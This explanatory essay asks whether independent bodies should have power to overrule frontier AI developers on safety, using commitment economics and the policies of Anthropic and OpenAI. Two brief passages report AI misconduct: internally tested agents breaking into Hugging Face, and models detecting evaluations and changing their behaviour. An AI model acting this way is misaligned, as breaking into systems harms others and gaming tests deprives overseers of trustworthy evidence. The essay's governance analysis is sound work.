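# Independent bodies with power to overrule frontier AI developers on safety

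## What does it mean to delegate a safety decision?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone mount a cyberattack or produce a biological weapon, and a model might also act against its developer's intentions. The law now covers some of these risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance document that compares its practices with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But for the most part, the developer's own management still decides whether a particular model is safe enough to train further or to sell.

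To delegate a safety decision is to give someone outside management the authority to make or block it, and to accept the result even when management disagrees. One reason to delegate is that caution is expensive, which gives management a reason to avoid it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring alone at about 20%, and a delayed release also costs sales. An oversight body is a group outside the developer's management that reviews its safety decisions. Override authority is the power to block or change such a decision against management's will, and a body can review decisions for years without having it. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or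 required) to hold it back". Delegation is one way for a company to place itself under such a requirement.

### What the developer decides

A safety decision is a decision to train, test, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model in view of the harm it could do. A model can do damage before any customer sees it, though public attention goes mostly to release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident, along with early evidence about the hacking abilities of the company's unreleased model Astra, as grounds for stronger safeguards at all stages of training.

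OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in a sealed computing environment, which for frontier training has no live internet connection. Employees use the model for practical work during internal deployment, and customers get it in external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI can also stop along the way. It has paused internal training, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its own standards.

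Instead of fully releasing or withholding a model, a developer can restrict it to customers whose identity it has checked, limit how much they use it, or reserve the most dangerous abilities for a few trusted users. The developer can withdraw the model only while running it on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

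### How a safety framework ties abilities to safeguards

Many frontier developers publish rules for making safety decisions. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that these documents share several elements, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing and some form of accountability inside and outside the company. At the core of the documents is a promise that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before it goes further. This is a safety commitment, a developer's public promise about how it will make a future safety decision.

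OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. It is concerned with harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, which include training it to refuse, monitoring what users ask for, and limiting who gets access. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and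 must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

OpenAI staff test the model and write up its capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on how harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group recommends release, more testing or different conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision.

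A developer's safety framework can discipline management's judgement with fairly definite thresholds, but the final decision still depends on that judgement. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but no test determines what is sufficient. The company may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, on conditions that include a public acknowledgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, together judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Developers also change the rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

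### Seven roles for an outside body

An outside body's role can range from commenting on a safety decision to making the final one. The roles below are ordered from least to most binding on the developer.

| Role | What the body can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion that the developer may ignore, or never ask for | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts what they make of its evidence |
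| Audit | Inspect what the developer did and report on it | Anthropic commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures |
| Certification | Declare that a product or company meets a standard, or refuse to | An accredited firm certifies a company's information security under the ISO 27001 standard |
| Duty to be consulted | Comment on a decision before the developer takes it | Anthropic's board must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the safety policy |
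| Right to delay | Hold up a decision for a limited time | The British House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year |
| Veto | Block a decision by acting against it | OpenAI's board may reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model |
| Prior approval | Keep a decision from taking effect until the body agrees | A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it |

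An auditor inspects and reports findings, while a certifier inspects and gives a yes or no that customers and insurers can act on, so a certifier's refusal hurts the developer even if it remains free to release. OpenAI's plans of September 2026 are for audit. As the Russian technology site iXBT described them in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), outside assessors would examine the company's safety cases, try out its protections, check its tests for dangerous abilities and investigate serious incidents. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessors would ask whether the evidence supports the argument and whether the company kept to its stated conditions. Their findings could change a particular model's safety case, but the article mentions no power to stop a release, and OpenAI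 and the assessors would agree on the audit's scope beforehand.

A developer with a duty to consult a safety body breaks its own rules if it acts without asking, but once it has asked, it can do as it likes. A right to delay gives the body some control over timing, which can matter a good deal when companies are racing each other. OpenAI explicitly denies its Safety Advisory Group this right, saying that leadership can decide without the group and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". A body needs at least a veto to have lasting power to override the developer.

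Prior approval is rare in AI. The nearest case involves Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report and then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on such an argument, but the policy requires approval when the argument plays "a major role". This difference matters because someone has to judge what counts as major. The approval also applies to a periodic report, not to each new model.

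One body can hold several roles, or a power that fits none of them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust advises the company's leadership on major decisions and can also appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Appointing directors lets the Trust choose who makes decisions, which may affect every later decision, but it doesn't let the Trust make those decisions itself.

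The ranking is also based on formal authority, the legal right to decide. Real authority, meaning actual control over the outcome, often lies with whoever has the information. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, observed that OpenAI's board learns of a model's dangers through groups whose membership the chief executive controls. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions for the board, can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. Directors in that position may hold a veto and never see a reason to use it. An auditor with no formal power might publish a finding so damaging that the company abandons a release.

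### Why silence means "go" under a veto and "stop" under prior approval

A body with either of the two strongest roles, veto or prior approval, can stop a model, but the roles have opposite results when the body does not act. Suppose a body has five members and needs three votes to act. Two members want to release a model, two want to stop it, and the fifth has not finished reading the file. If the body holds a veto, the developer can release the model because there are only two votes to block it, whereas if release requires prior approval, the developer cannot release it because there are only two votes to approve it.

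A hypothetical example shows how much the choice between a veto and prior approval can matter. Suppose the body decides in time in 70% of cases and is right in 90% of those, for dangerous and harmless models alike. Under a veto, 37% of dangerous models are released, because the body either doesn't decide in time (30%) or decides wrongly (7%). Under prior approval, only the 7% it wrongly approves are released. But prior approval also holds back 37% of harmless models, compared with 7% under a veto. Both differences are 30 percentage points, which is the share of cases the body doesn't decide in time, so the two rules would produce the same figures if it always decided in time.

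In practice, the choice between a veto and prior approval would still affect how people behave. A developer facing a veto may gain by sending its file late or by sending far too much material. A developer that needs approval is harmed by delay, so it has good reason to answer questions quickly. Under a veto the body has to find a fault, whereas under prior approval the developer has to make a case for release. Small clauses in the rules can remove these differences. If the rules treat thirty days without an answer as consent, prior approval works like a veto after the thirtieth day. If they suspend a release for as long as the review lasts, a veto comes close to prior approval.

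### Independence, preferences and beliefs

People who call for an "independent" body often mean several things at once. One is independence of status, which depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the members. Another concerns preferences, or how a person weighs the harm a model may do against the benefits of building or releasing it. A third concerns beliefs about how likely that harm is.

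The United States Federal Reserve has strong independence of status. According to Caputo, it is funded by interest on its own securities rather than by Congress, and its governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms and can be removed only for cause. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one year at a time. Such ties make capture easier, meaning that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The Federal Reserve's protections allow a governor to disagree with the president, but they do not ensure that the governor will.

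Simple arithmetic keeps preferences and beliefs apart. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, H the harm if things go badly, p the probability of that harm, and w the weight a person gives to harm relative to benefit. The person favours release when

B > w × p × H, or equivalently p < B / (w × H).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the highest risk the person will accept. For given benefits and harms, the person's preferences determine that limit, and their beliefs determine p. If the harm would be fifty times as large as the benefit, and the chief executive weighs the two equally (w = 1), the limit is 2%. The chief executive puts the risk at 1%, and so wants to release.

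An independent expert, whom the company neither pays nor can dismiss, might weigh risk exactly as the chief executive does. Her limit would then also be 2%. If she read the evidence the same way too, she would vote to release in this case and in every other case where the chief executive would. Her independence would still be useful, because if she found an error in the tests and came to think the risk was 3%, she could say so without fear of losing her job. But when the two agreed on the size of a risk, she would be no more cautious about it than the chief executive.

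A more cautious employee gives harm four times the weight the chief executive does, so the highest risk he will accept is 0.5%. He agrees with the estimate of 1% and votes to stop. His preferences differ sharply from the chief executive's, but he has no independence of status because the chief executive can move him to other work before the next vote.

The third member is an outsider who shares the company's values, including its limit of 2%, but puts the risk higher, at 4%. She also votes to stop, so her vote looks the same as the employee's. Suppose further tests then persuade everyone that the risk is 1%. The outsider now votes to release, while the employee, who thought the risk was 1% all along, still votes to stop. Evidence can settle a difference in beliefs but not, by itself, a difference in preferences. A safer model can make the difference in preferences irrelevant, because all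 the members would vote to release if the risk were below 0.5%.

Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports cover competence and independence, but not how much risk a reviewer would accept. Anthropic looks for reviewers who have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and incentives to be candid, and it excludes those with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the power to approve the selection, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Leaving out risk tolerance may be reasonable when reviewers only report. But if the same rules were used to choose a decision-maker, they would leave open what that person would decide, even when the facts are not in dispute.

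Delegating a safety decision therefore raises three problems. The first is credibility. A promise is credible if others have reason to expect the developer to keep it, given the developer's incentives. Even a sincere promise can fail through time inconsistency, which occurs when the plan that was best for the developer at the time of the announcement is no longer best when it has to act. The second problem is choosing the members, including how much more cautious than management they should be, how much they need to know about AI, and who may appoint and remove them. The third is judgement without full verification. The members will have to approve or reject a model whose dangers nobody has fully measured, using evidence that comes largely from the company that wants to release it.

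## Why might a developer break a safety promise that it meant?

Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account of how time inconsistency can defeat a sincere promise in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a paper on economic policy that helped them win the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. Until then, as the economist Stanley Fischer observed, the general argument for tying a government to a rule looked weak, because a government free to choose could always adopt whatever policy the rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott showed that this freedom can make everyone worse off.

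### Houses on a flood plain

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. Suppose the government announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need a dam. But people can foresee that once the houses are there, protecting them will be worth the cost and the government will do it. So they build on the flood plain, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

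Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on the goal and that the government knows what its actions will do, so neither ignorance nor malice can explain the result. The problem comes from the order of events. By the time the government decides whether to build dams, people have already built houses, so it takes the houses as given and ignores the fact that people built them because they expected dams.

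A simplified version of their mathematics makes the omission visible. Let x be what people do first, π what the government does afterwards, and S(x, π) the value of the outcome to society. A government that decides at the end treats x as fixed and chooses π so that

∂S/∂π = 0.

But people chose x by predicting π. The best plan, seen from the beginning, also counts the effect of the expected policy on what people do:

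∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x) × (dx/dπ) = 0.

The two conditions agree only if expectations don't change what people do, or if what people do makes no difference to society.

### From January to September

Suppose a developer promises in January to hold back its next model until it has good safeguards against misuse. Many people then make decisions that depend on whether they believe the promise. Researchers who worry about the risks may join the company. Customers may build products on its models, and investors may accept a lower return if they think a ruinous accident is less likely. Governments may decide that a stricter law can wait. Rivals may make similar promises, which puts each developer at less of a disadvantage for being cautious. Anthropic intended its own policy to have several of these effects, and reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

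As a hypothetical example, let all these gains be worth 40 to the developer, and let the cost of holding the model back be 25. The 25 already allows for any harm that the developer expects to avoid and cares about. The developer's results are then:

| | Others believe the promise | Others do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| It holds the model back | 40 − 25 = 15 | −25 |
| It releases the model | 40 | 0 |

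In January the developer wants to be believed and to keep its word. That outcome is worth 15 to it, whereas making no promise is worth nothing.

By September the model is finished. The developer has already spent the money to train it, so releasing it brings in revenue at little further cost. A rival has just launched a similar model. The developer loses customers each week it delays, and holding back prevents less harm than it would have, since attackers can use the rival's model. The researchers have joined and the government has shelved its bill, and the developer keeps most of those gains for some time whatever it does next. Releasing the model leaves it 25 better off in either column of the table. Management may have foreseen all of this in January, and may still care about safety as much as it did then.

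Outsiders can also predict that the developer will break its promise. If they do, they won't believe the promise in January, and the developer gets 0 instead of the 15 it could have had. If its own engineers also expect management to waive the rule, they have less reason to work on safeguards, and none are ready in September. Waiting then takes even longer, which makes the waiver more attractive. The missing safeguards play the same role as the houses in the flood plain example.

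### Three other reasons for dropping a promise

A developer may also drop a promise because of new evidence. Tests might show that a model is much less capable of helping with weapons than people feared. In the earlier inequality, B > w × p × H, this lowers p, the probability of harm, so releasing the model may now be right. New evidence is the only one of the three reasons that can justify breaking the promise. An oversight body should therefore be free to approve a release when the evidence changes. It can also check whether that evidence would persuade someone who doesn't profit from the release.

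Some developers may never have meant the promise. They may have planned to release the model all along and only wanted the benefits of seeming careful. A company's willingness to give an outside body a real veto can help show whether it was sincere, because a company that intends to break its word has more to lose from the veto. But an insincere company can also set up a body with an impressive name and no power, so outsiders need to check what the body can block.

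The third possibility is that most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so it may give that harm too little weight in both January and September. Its preferences differ from the public's but don't change over time. Time inconsistency can arise without any such conflict. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. A developer that is content to impose risks on others has little reason to hand its decisions to a body that would count those risks in full, so a government would probably have to require it to.

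With time inconsistency, by contrast, the developer itself gains from delegating, because in January it wants to be held to its promise in September. It needs a decision-maker who will be less tempted than it will be to break the promise in September. The economist Kenneth Rogoff later worked out this idea for central banks.

A reversal is time inconsistency if the developer would still have wanted to be bound had it known in January everything that would happen by September. If it would have written a different promise, it has learned something and reasonably changed its mind. Kydland and Prescott noted that a plan may depend on later events, so a developer could also write exceptions into its promise. If it promised to hold back "unless a rival releases a comparable model", people would know in January what they were relying on.

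### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's summary, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In version 2.2, published in May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, Anthropic would pause training until it had improved that security.

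In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic promised to delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, such as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race with a company whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is where a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. A clarification in April 2026 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it could have done without any policy.

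Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Some of the protections needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report by RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could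 have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

A critic can reply that competition was not new in 2026, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. A promise to pause also matters most when others won't. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, pausing alone while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". By then it had also received some of the benefits of the pledge, since other companies had adopted similar frameworks and lawmakers had drawn on them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged AI companies' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design.

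The case seems to be partly a reasonable change of mind and partly time inconsistency. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how unclear the tests would be, and if it had, it might well have chosen other thresholds. But unclear tests don't explain why the duty to pause should depend on who is ahead. The reason for that change is competition, which Anthropic could have foreseen.

However, Anthropic may never have wanted to be bound in a race against a careless rival, in which case version 3.0 turned an existing exception into the general rule. In a footnote to version 2.2, it had already said that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the United States government to act. Anthropic also says that it made the change before reaching the higher levels, so it wasn't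 trying to free a finished model from the old rules. But it may have been close to those levels. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds for automating AI research.

### OpenAI's unwritten safeguards for Critical models

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework did not specify which safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. OpenAI intended to add them in an update before any of its models reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors whether OpenAI keeps to its charitable mission, the company had still not made the update when it placed Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it would revise the framework, but the April 2025 version was still in force when the campaign published its report in September.

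OpenAI did take costly precautions in the meantime. It paused some of Astra's training and testing, and introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising measures that the framework was meant to settle beforehand.

This is weaker evidence of time inconsistency than it may look, because there was no detailed plan for OpenAI to break. In 2025 it would have been hard to write good rules for hacking abilities that no model yet had. The Hugging Face break-in was also new evidence, and OpenAI responded with more caution. But OpenAI did clearly miss its own deadline for the update.

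Delaying the writing of safeguards still allows time inconsistency. A company that writes them when a model is nearly ready knows which ones would hold up the launch and can choose the least burdensome, whereas a year earlier it could only have guessed. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they would have no earlier version for comparison.

### Reputation, publication and legal penalties

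A developer might keep its promises without any outside body because it wants people to believe the next one. Suppose the choice in the table comes up with every new model, and nobody trusts the developer again after it breaks its word. Breaking the promise then saves 25 now and gives up 15 on each later model. If d is the weight the developer gives to each model relative to the one before it, keeping the promise pays when

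25 ≤ 15 × d / (1 − d),

which means that d must be at least 0.625. That is not very demanding. But if holding back one particular model would cost five times as much, d must be about 0.89. A developer that expects this model to decide the race will give the next one much less weight than that.

Concern for its reputation also discourages a developer from breaking a promise only if people can recognise that the promise was broken. When nobody can be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can decide that it hasn't. It can also change the policy openly and explain why, as Anthropic did, leaving people to disagree about whether it broke its promise.

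Publication makes a broken promise easier to notice. Anthropic now relies on publication more heavily. It releases regular Risk Reports and grades its own progress on a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says that these goals are not hard commitments. A reader of the reports can complain about a release but can't stop it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point about outside testers in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), saying that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what they find. Publication may also become less informative as models improve. Rost noted that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so even a complete set of published results could mislead. Rost also suggested that disclosure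 does less good in general as AI systems outgrow their overseers, but offered this as a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases.

Legal penalties could make it unprofitable to break a promise. In the example, a fine of more than 25 would do so if it were certain to be imposed. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act exposes OpenAI to penalties if it doesn't follow its May 2026 governance document. But OpenAI wrote that document itself, and Not For Private Gain found it narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The governance document leaves out the framework's commitment to stop development at the Critical level, and it applies largely to models that OpenAI releases to customers, while the framework also covers internal use. Penalizing companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. And the fine comes after the breach, when the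 harm may already have happened.

Kydland and Prescott proposed a different remedy. They wanted rules that were simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect. With a two-year delay, the old pledge to pause would have stayed in force until February 2028, but the thresholds that Anthropic had found so hard to test would have stayed too, which is why a slow rule needs an exception for emergencies. If management decides what counts as an emergency, it may well see a rival's launch in September as one.

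## How does a more cautious decision-maker make the promise credible, and how cautious should it be?

A developer that can't list every emergency in advance can still choose who will decide what counts as one. If its managers would see a rival's launch as an emergency, the developer can give the decision to people who wouldn't. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) analyzes what sort of person should run a central bank that faces this kind of temptation.

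### The banker who dislikes inflation too much

Workers and employers agree on wages months ahead, allowing for the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. A central bank that wants more employment than the economy normally provides therefore has a reason to let inflation exceed expectations. But workers expect this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

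Rogoff's remedy was to appoint a central banker who gives inflation "too large" a weight compared with society. People know she has less to gain from surprising them, so they expect lower inflation, and she delivers it. But when something unforeseen happens, such as a jump in the price of oil, she will fight inflation harder than society would like, and employment will swing more. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

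This works because a government that can't commit itself to a policy can often commit itself to a person, whose known character stands in for the missing commitment. Besanko and Spulber (1992), in *Delegation, Commitment, and the Regulatory Mandate*, applied the idea to pollution. As Evans, Levine and colleagues (2011) summarise it in *Delegation to Independent Regulators and the Ratchet Effect*, a legislature that can't commit to a pollution standard may gain by choosing a regulator whose preferences differ from its own.

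The appointment has to last. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalled that referees dismissed an independent central bank as a veil that the government could remove whenever it liked. He answered that even moderate obstacles to interference might be enough.

### Rogoff's equations applied to a safety decision

Nobody seems to have published a version of Rogoff's model for AI developers. The closest work may be *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, but doesn't address the choice of decision-maker. The version below is therefore an illustration. It can show which considerations call for more or less caution, but its numbers aren't estimates for any real company.

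Let x be how much more risk the decision-maker accepts than the developer promised, so that x = 0 means the developer keeps its promise exactly. Let xₑ be the value of x that outsiders expected when they decided whether to join the company, buy its products or press for a stricter law. Once they have decided, the developer can gain by taking more risk than they expected, and k is how far beyond their expectation it would like to go for that gain.

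Sometimes caution turns out to cost more or less than anyone foresaw. A wave of cyberattacks might begin that a new AI model could help stop, so that each week of delay does real damage. Let e be this unforeseen cost. It is zero on average and has variance v, so a larger v means bigger surprises. Finally, let m be the weight the developer puts on benefits relative to risk. The developer's loss is

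L = ½[x² + m(x − xₑ − e − k)²].

The first term is the loss when risk departs from the promised level, and the second is the loss from missing out on benefits. Squaring gives large departures disproportionate weight, but it also counts being safer than promised as a loss, which makes more sense for inflation because inflation can be too low.

Suppose the developer decides for itself after it has seen e. It takes xₑ as given and picks the x at which a small change no longer reduces the loss:

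x + m(x − xₑ − e − k) = 0, which gives x = m(xₑ + e + k)/(1 + m).

Outsiders can work this out too, except that they don't yet know e. Their best forecast uses its average value, zero, so xₑ = m(xₑ + k)/(1 + m). Solving this gives xₑ = mk, and putting that back into the developer's choice gives

x = mk + me/(1 + m).

The first part, mk, is the time inconsistency from the January promise. The developer takes extra risk to exceed what outsiders expected, but they expected exactly that much, so it gains nothing. The second part is a reasonable response to events, because the developer takes more risk when caution means giving up unusually large benefits and less when it means giving up little. An ideal arrangement would remove the first part and keep the second.

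### The best level of caution

Now let an oversight body decide, with weight n on benefits in place of m. By the same steps it chooses x = nk + ne/(1 + n). A smaller n reduces the useless extra risk but also weakens the response to events. To see how the developer itself fares, put the body's choice into the developer's own loss and take the average:

expected loss = ½[n²k² + mk² + v(n² + m)/(1 + n)²].

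The loss is lowest when

nk² = v(m − n)/(1 + n)³.

The left side is the harm from making the body slightly less cautious, since outsiders then expect more risk. The right side is the benefit of letting it respond more fully to events. The results below are for m, k and v all equal to 1.

| Who decides | Extra risk that outsiders foresee | Unforeseen events | Gain that nobody can obtain | Expected loss |
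|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (n = 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| A body that cares only about risk (n = 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The best body (n ≈ 0.31) | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| A perfectly enforced rule that allows for e | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The third column never changes because nobody can surprise outsiders on average. The best body closes about three quarters of the gap between the developer's own result and that of the perfect rule. That body still takes slightly more risk than the developer promised, and outsiders expect it to.

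The best n lies between 0 and 1 because a small move away from either extreme does more good than harm. A body with the developer's own preferences already responds to events as the developer would want, so making it slightly more cautious does almno damage to that response and clearly reduces the extra risk. A body that cares only about risk takes no extra risk, so giving it a slight concern for benefits adds almost none, while the ability to respond to events is worth a good deal. Rogoff used the same reasoning to show that the weight on inflation should be large but finite.

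A body with n = 0.31 gives risk about three times as much weight relative to benefits as the developer does, but the exact value hardly matters. In this example, any n between 0.15 and 0.5 keeps the loss at about 0.90 or less, so members could be anywhere from twice to nearly seven times as cautious as management. A developer could simply choose members who are clearly more cautious than its managers but would sometimes approve a risky release for a good reason.

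The best n depends much more on the sizes of the temptation and the surprises. If k doubles to 2, the best n falls to about 0.14. If the surprises are typically twice as large instead (v = 4), it rises to about 0.53, and a body that cares only about risk becomes worse than no body, with a loss of 2.5 compared with the developer's 2.0. If k = 0, so that the developer has no temptation to exceed expectations, the condition reduces to n = m, and the best body has exactly the developer's preferences. The developer then gains nothing from more cautious members, though it may still gain from independent ones.

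Competition makes these sizes hard to judge. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends requirements that tighten when AI abilities advance quickly, to reduce the pressure on companies to race. That fits the equations if racing raises k. But, as the paper acknowledges, its index of how fast the field is moving can't by itself separate racing from genuine acceleration. Genuine acceleration might bring more unforeseen events, and therefore a larger v, which would call for more flexibility.

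In a quite different model, strictness also helps only up to a point. *Both eyes open* (2023) simulates a market in which AI companies choose between safe and unsafe development, and regulators differ in how often they catch the unsafe ones. Under one set of assumptions, a detection rate of about 0.6 best aligned the companies' choices with what society wanted. Giving regulators stronger incentives beyond that point led them to punish companies that society would have preferred to leave alone.

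Sometimes the useful bias is toward the firm rather than toward caution. Evans and colleagues studied a government that buys services from a firm without knowing how efficient it is. If an efficient firm shows how cheaply it can work, the government demands more next time, so the firm hides its efficiency. In their simulations, a government could do better by appointing a regulator who cared more about the firm's profits than the government did, because the firm would then have less to fear from revealing its efficiency. In each case, the appointee's bias offsets the temptation of whoever makes the appointment. The government was tempted to demand more once it knew the firm was efficient, while an AI developer is tempted to release too soon.

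### Could a rule or a penalty do better?

The perfect rule in the table has a lower loss than any body, but it works only if someone besides the developer can check e. If only the developer knows how costly caution has become, it can claim an emergency whenever it wants to release. A rule that ignores e holds the risk at x = 0 and gives a loss of 1.00, no better than a body that cares only about risk. Rogoff gave a monetary example of the same danger in 2021, arguing that Milton Friedman's proposed constitutional rule for fixed growth in the money supply would have been a mistake because Friedman didn't foresee how new ways of paying would destabilise the demand for money.

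Economists have looked for arrangements between a fixed rule and full freedom. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) asked how much freedom to give a central bank with private information about the economy. They concluded that the bank should be free to choose any inflation rate up to a cap, and that the cap should be tighter when the temptation to inflate is strong relative to the value of the bank's information. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a maximum risk that even the oversight body could not let it exceed. Within that limit, the body could weigh urgent benefits against danger.

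An escape clause suspends the usual rule after an exceptionally large shock. Rogoff believes central banks made the 2008 recession deeper by failing to use one quickly. A developer could combine a very cautious body with a clause for extreme cases, such as an attack on hospitals that only an unreleased AI model could stop. The clause would need to specify who judges whether a case is extreme.

The developer could also keep a decision-maker who shares its preferences and penalize him for taking risks. In the example, a personal penalty of 1 for each unit of x would remove the extra risk and leave his response to events intact, so the loss would fall to 0.75. But Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, showed that a more conservative banker can remain worthwhile even when the government can also use such contracts, or targets for inflation and employment.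 In their model, workers learn something about the coming shock before they agree on wages, so the size of the temptation varies, and a fixed penalty can't adjust to it. The same could happen if customers and regulators hear about a rival's launch before they decide how far to trust a developer. The penalty also has to depend on the risk taken, which nobody at an AI company can measure well enough to put in a pay contract.

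### Outsiders have to know how cautious the members are

The calculations so far assume that outsiders know n and adjust what they expect. Suppose the developer appoints the best body, but outsiders think its members share management's preferences and so expect xₑ = 1. The body accepts an average risk of only 0.47, and the developer's loss is about 1.60, worse than the 1.25 with no body. The developer is being cautious without gaining outsiders' trust, as it would be if it kept a promise that nobody believed.

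Evans and colleagues argue that people can often recognise a regulator's preferences before he takes office. Their example is Tom Winsor, whom the British government named as rail regulator in 1999. He had a record of siding with passengers when he was a legal adviser to the regulator. Before he took up the post, he made announcements about a coming review of rail prices, and shares in Railtrack, which owned the tracks, fell by 35 pence even though the company had just reported record profits. One fall in a share price is weak evidence, but investors seemed to be reacting to the kind of regulator they expected him to be.

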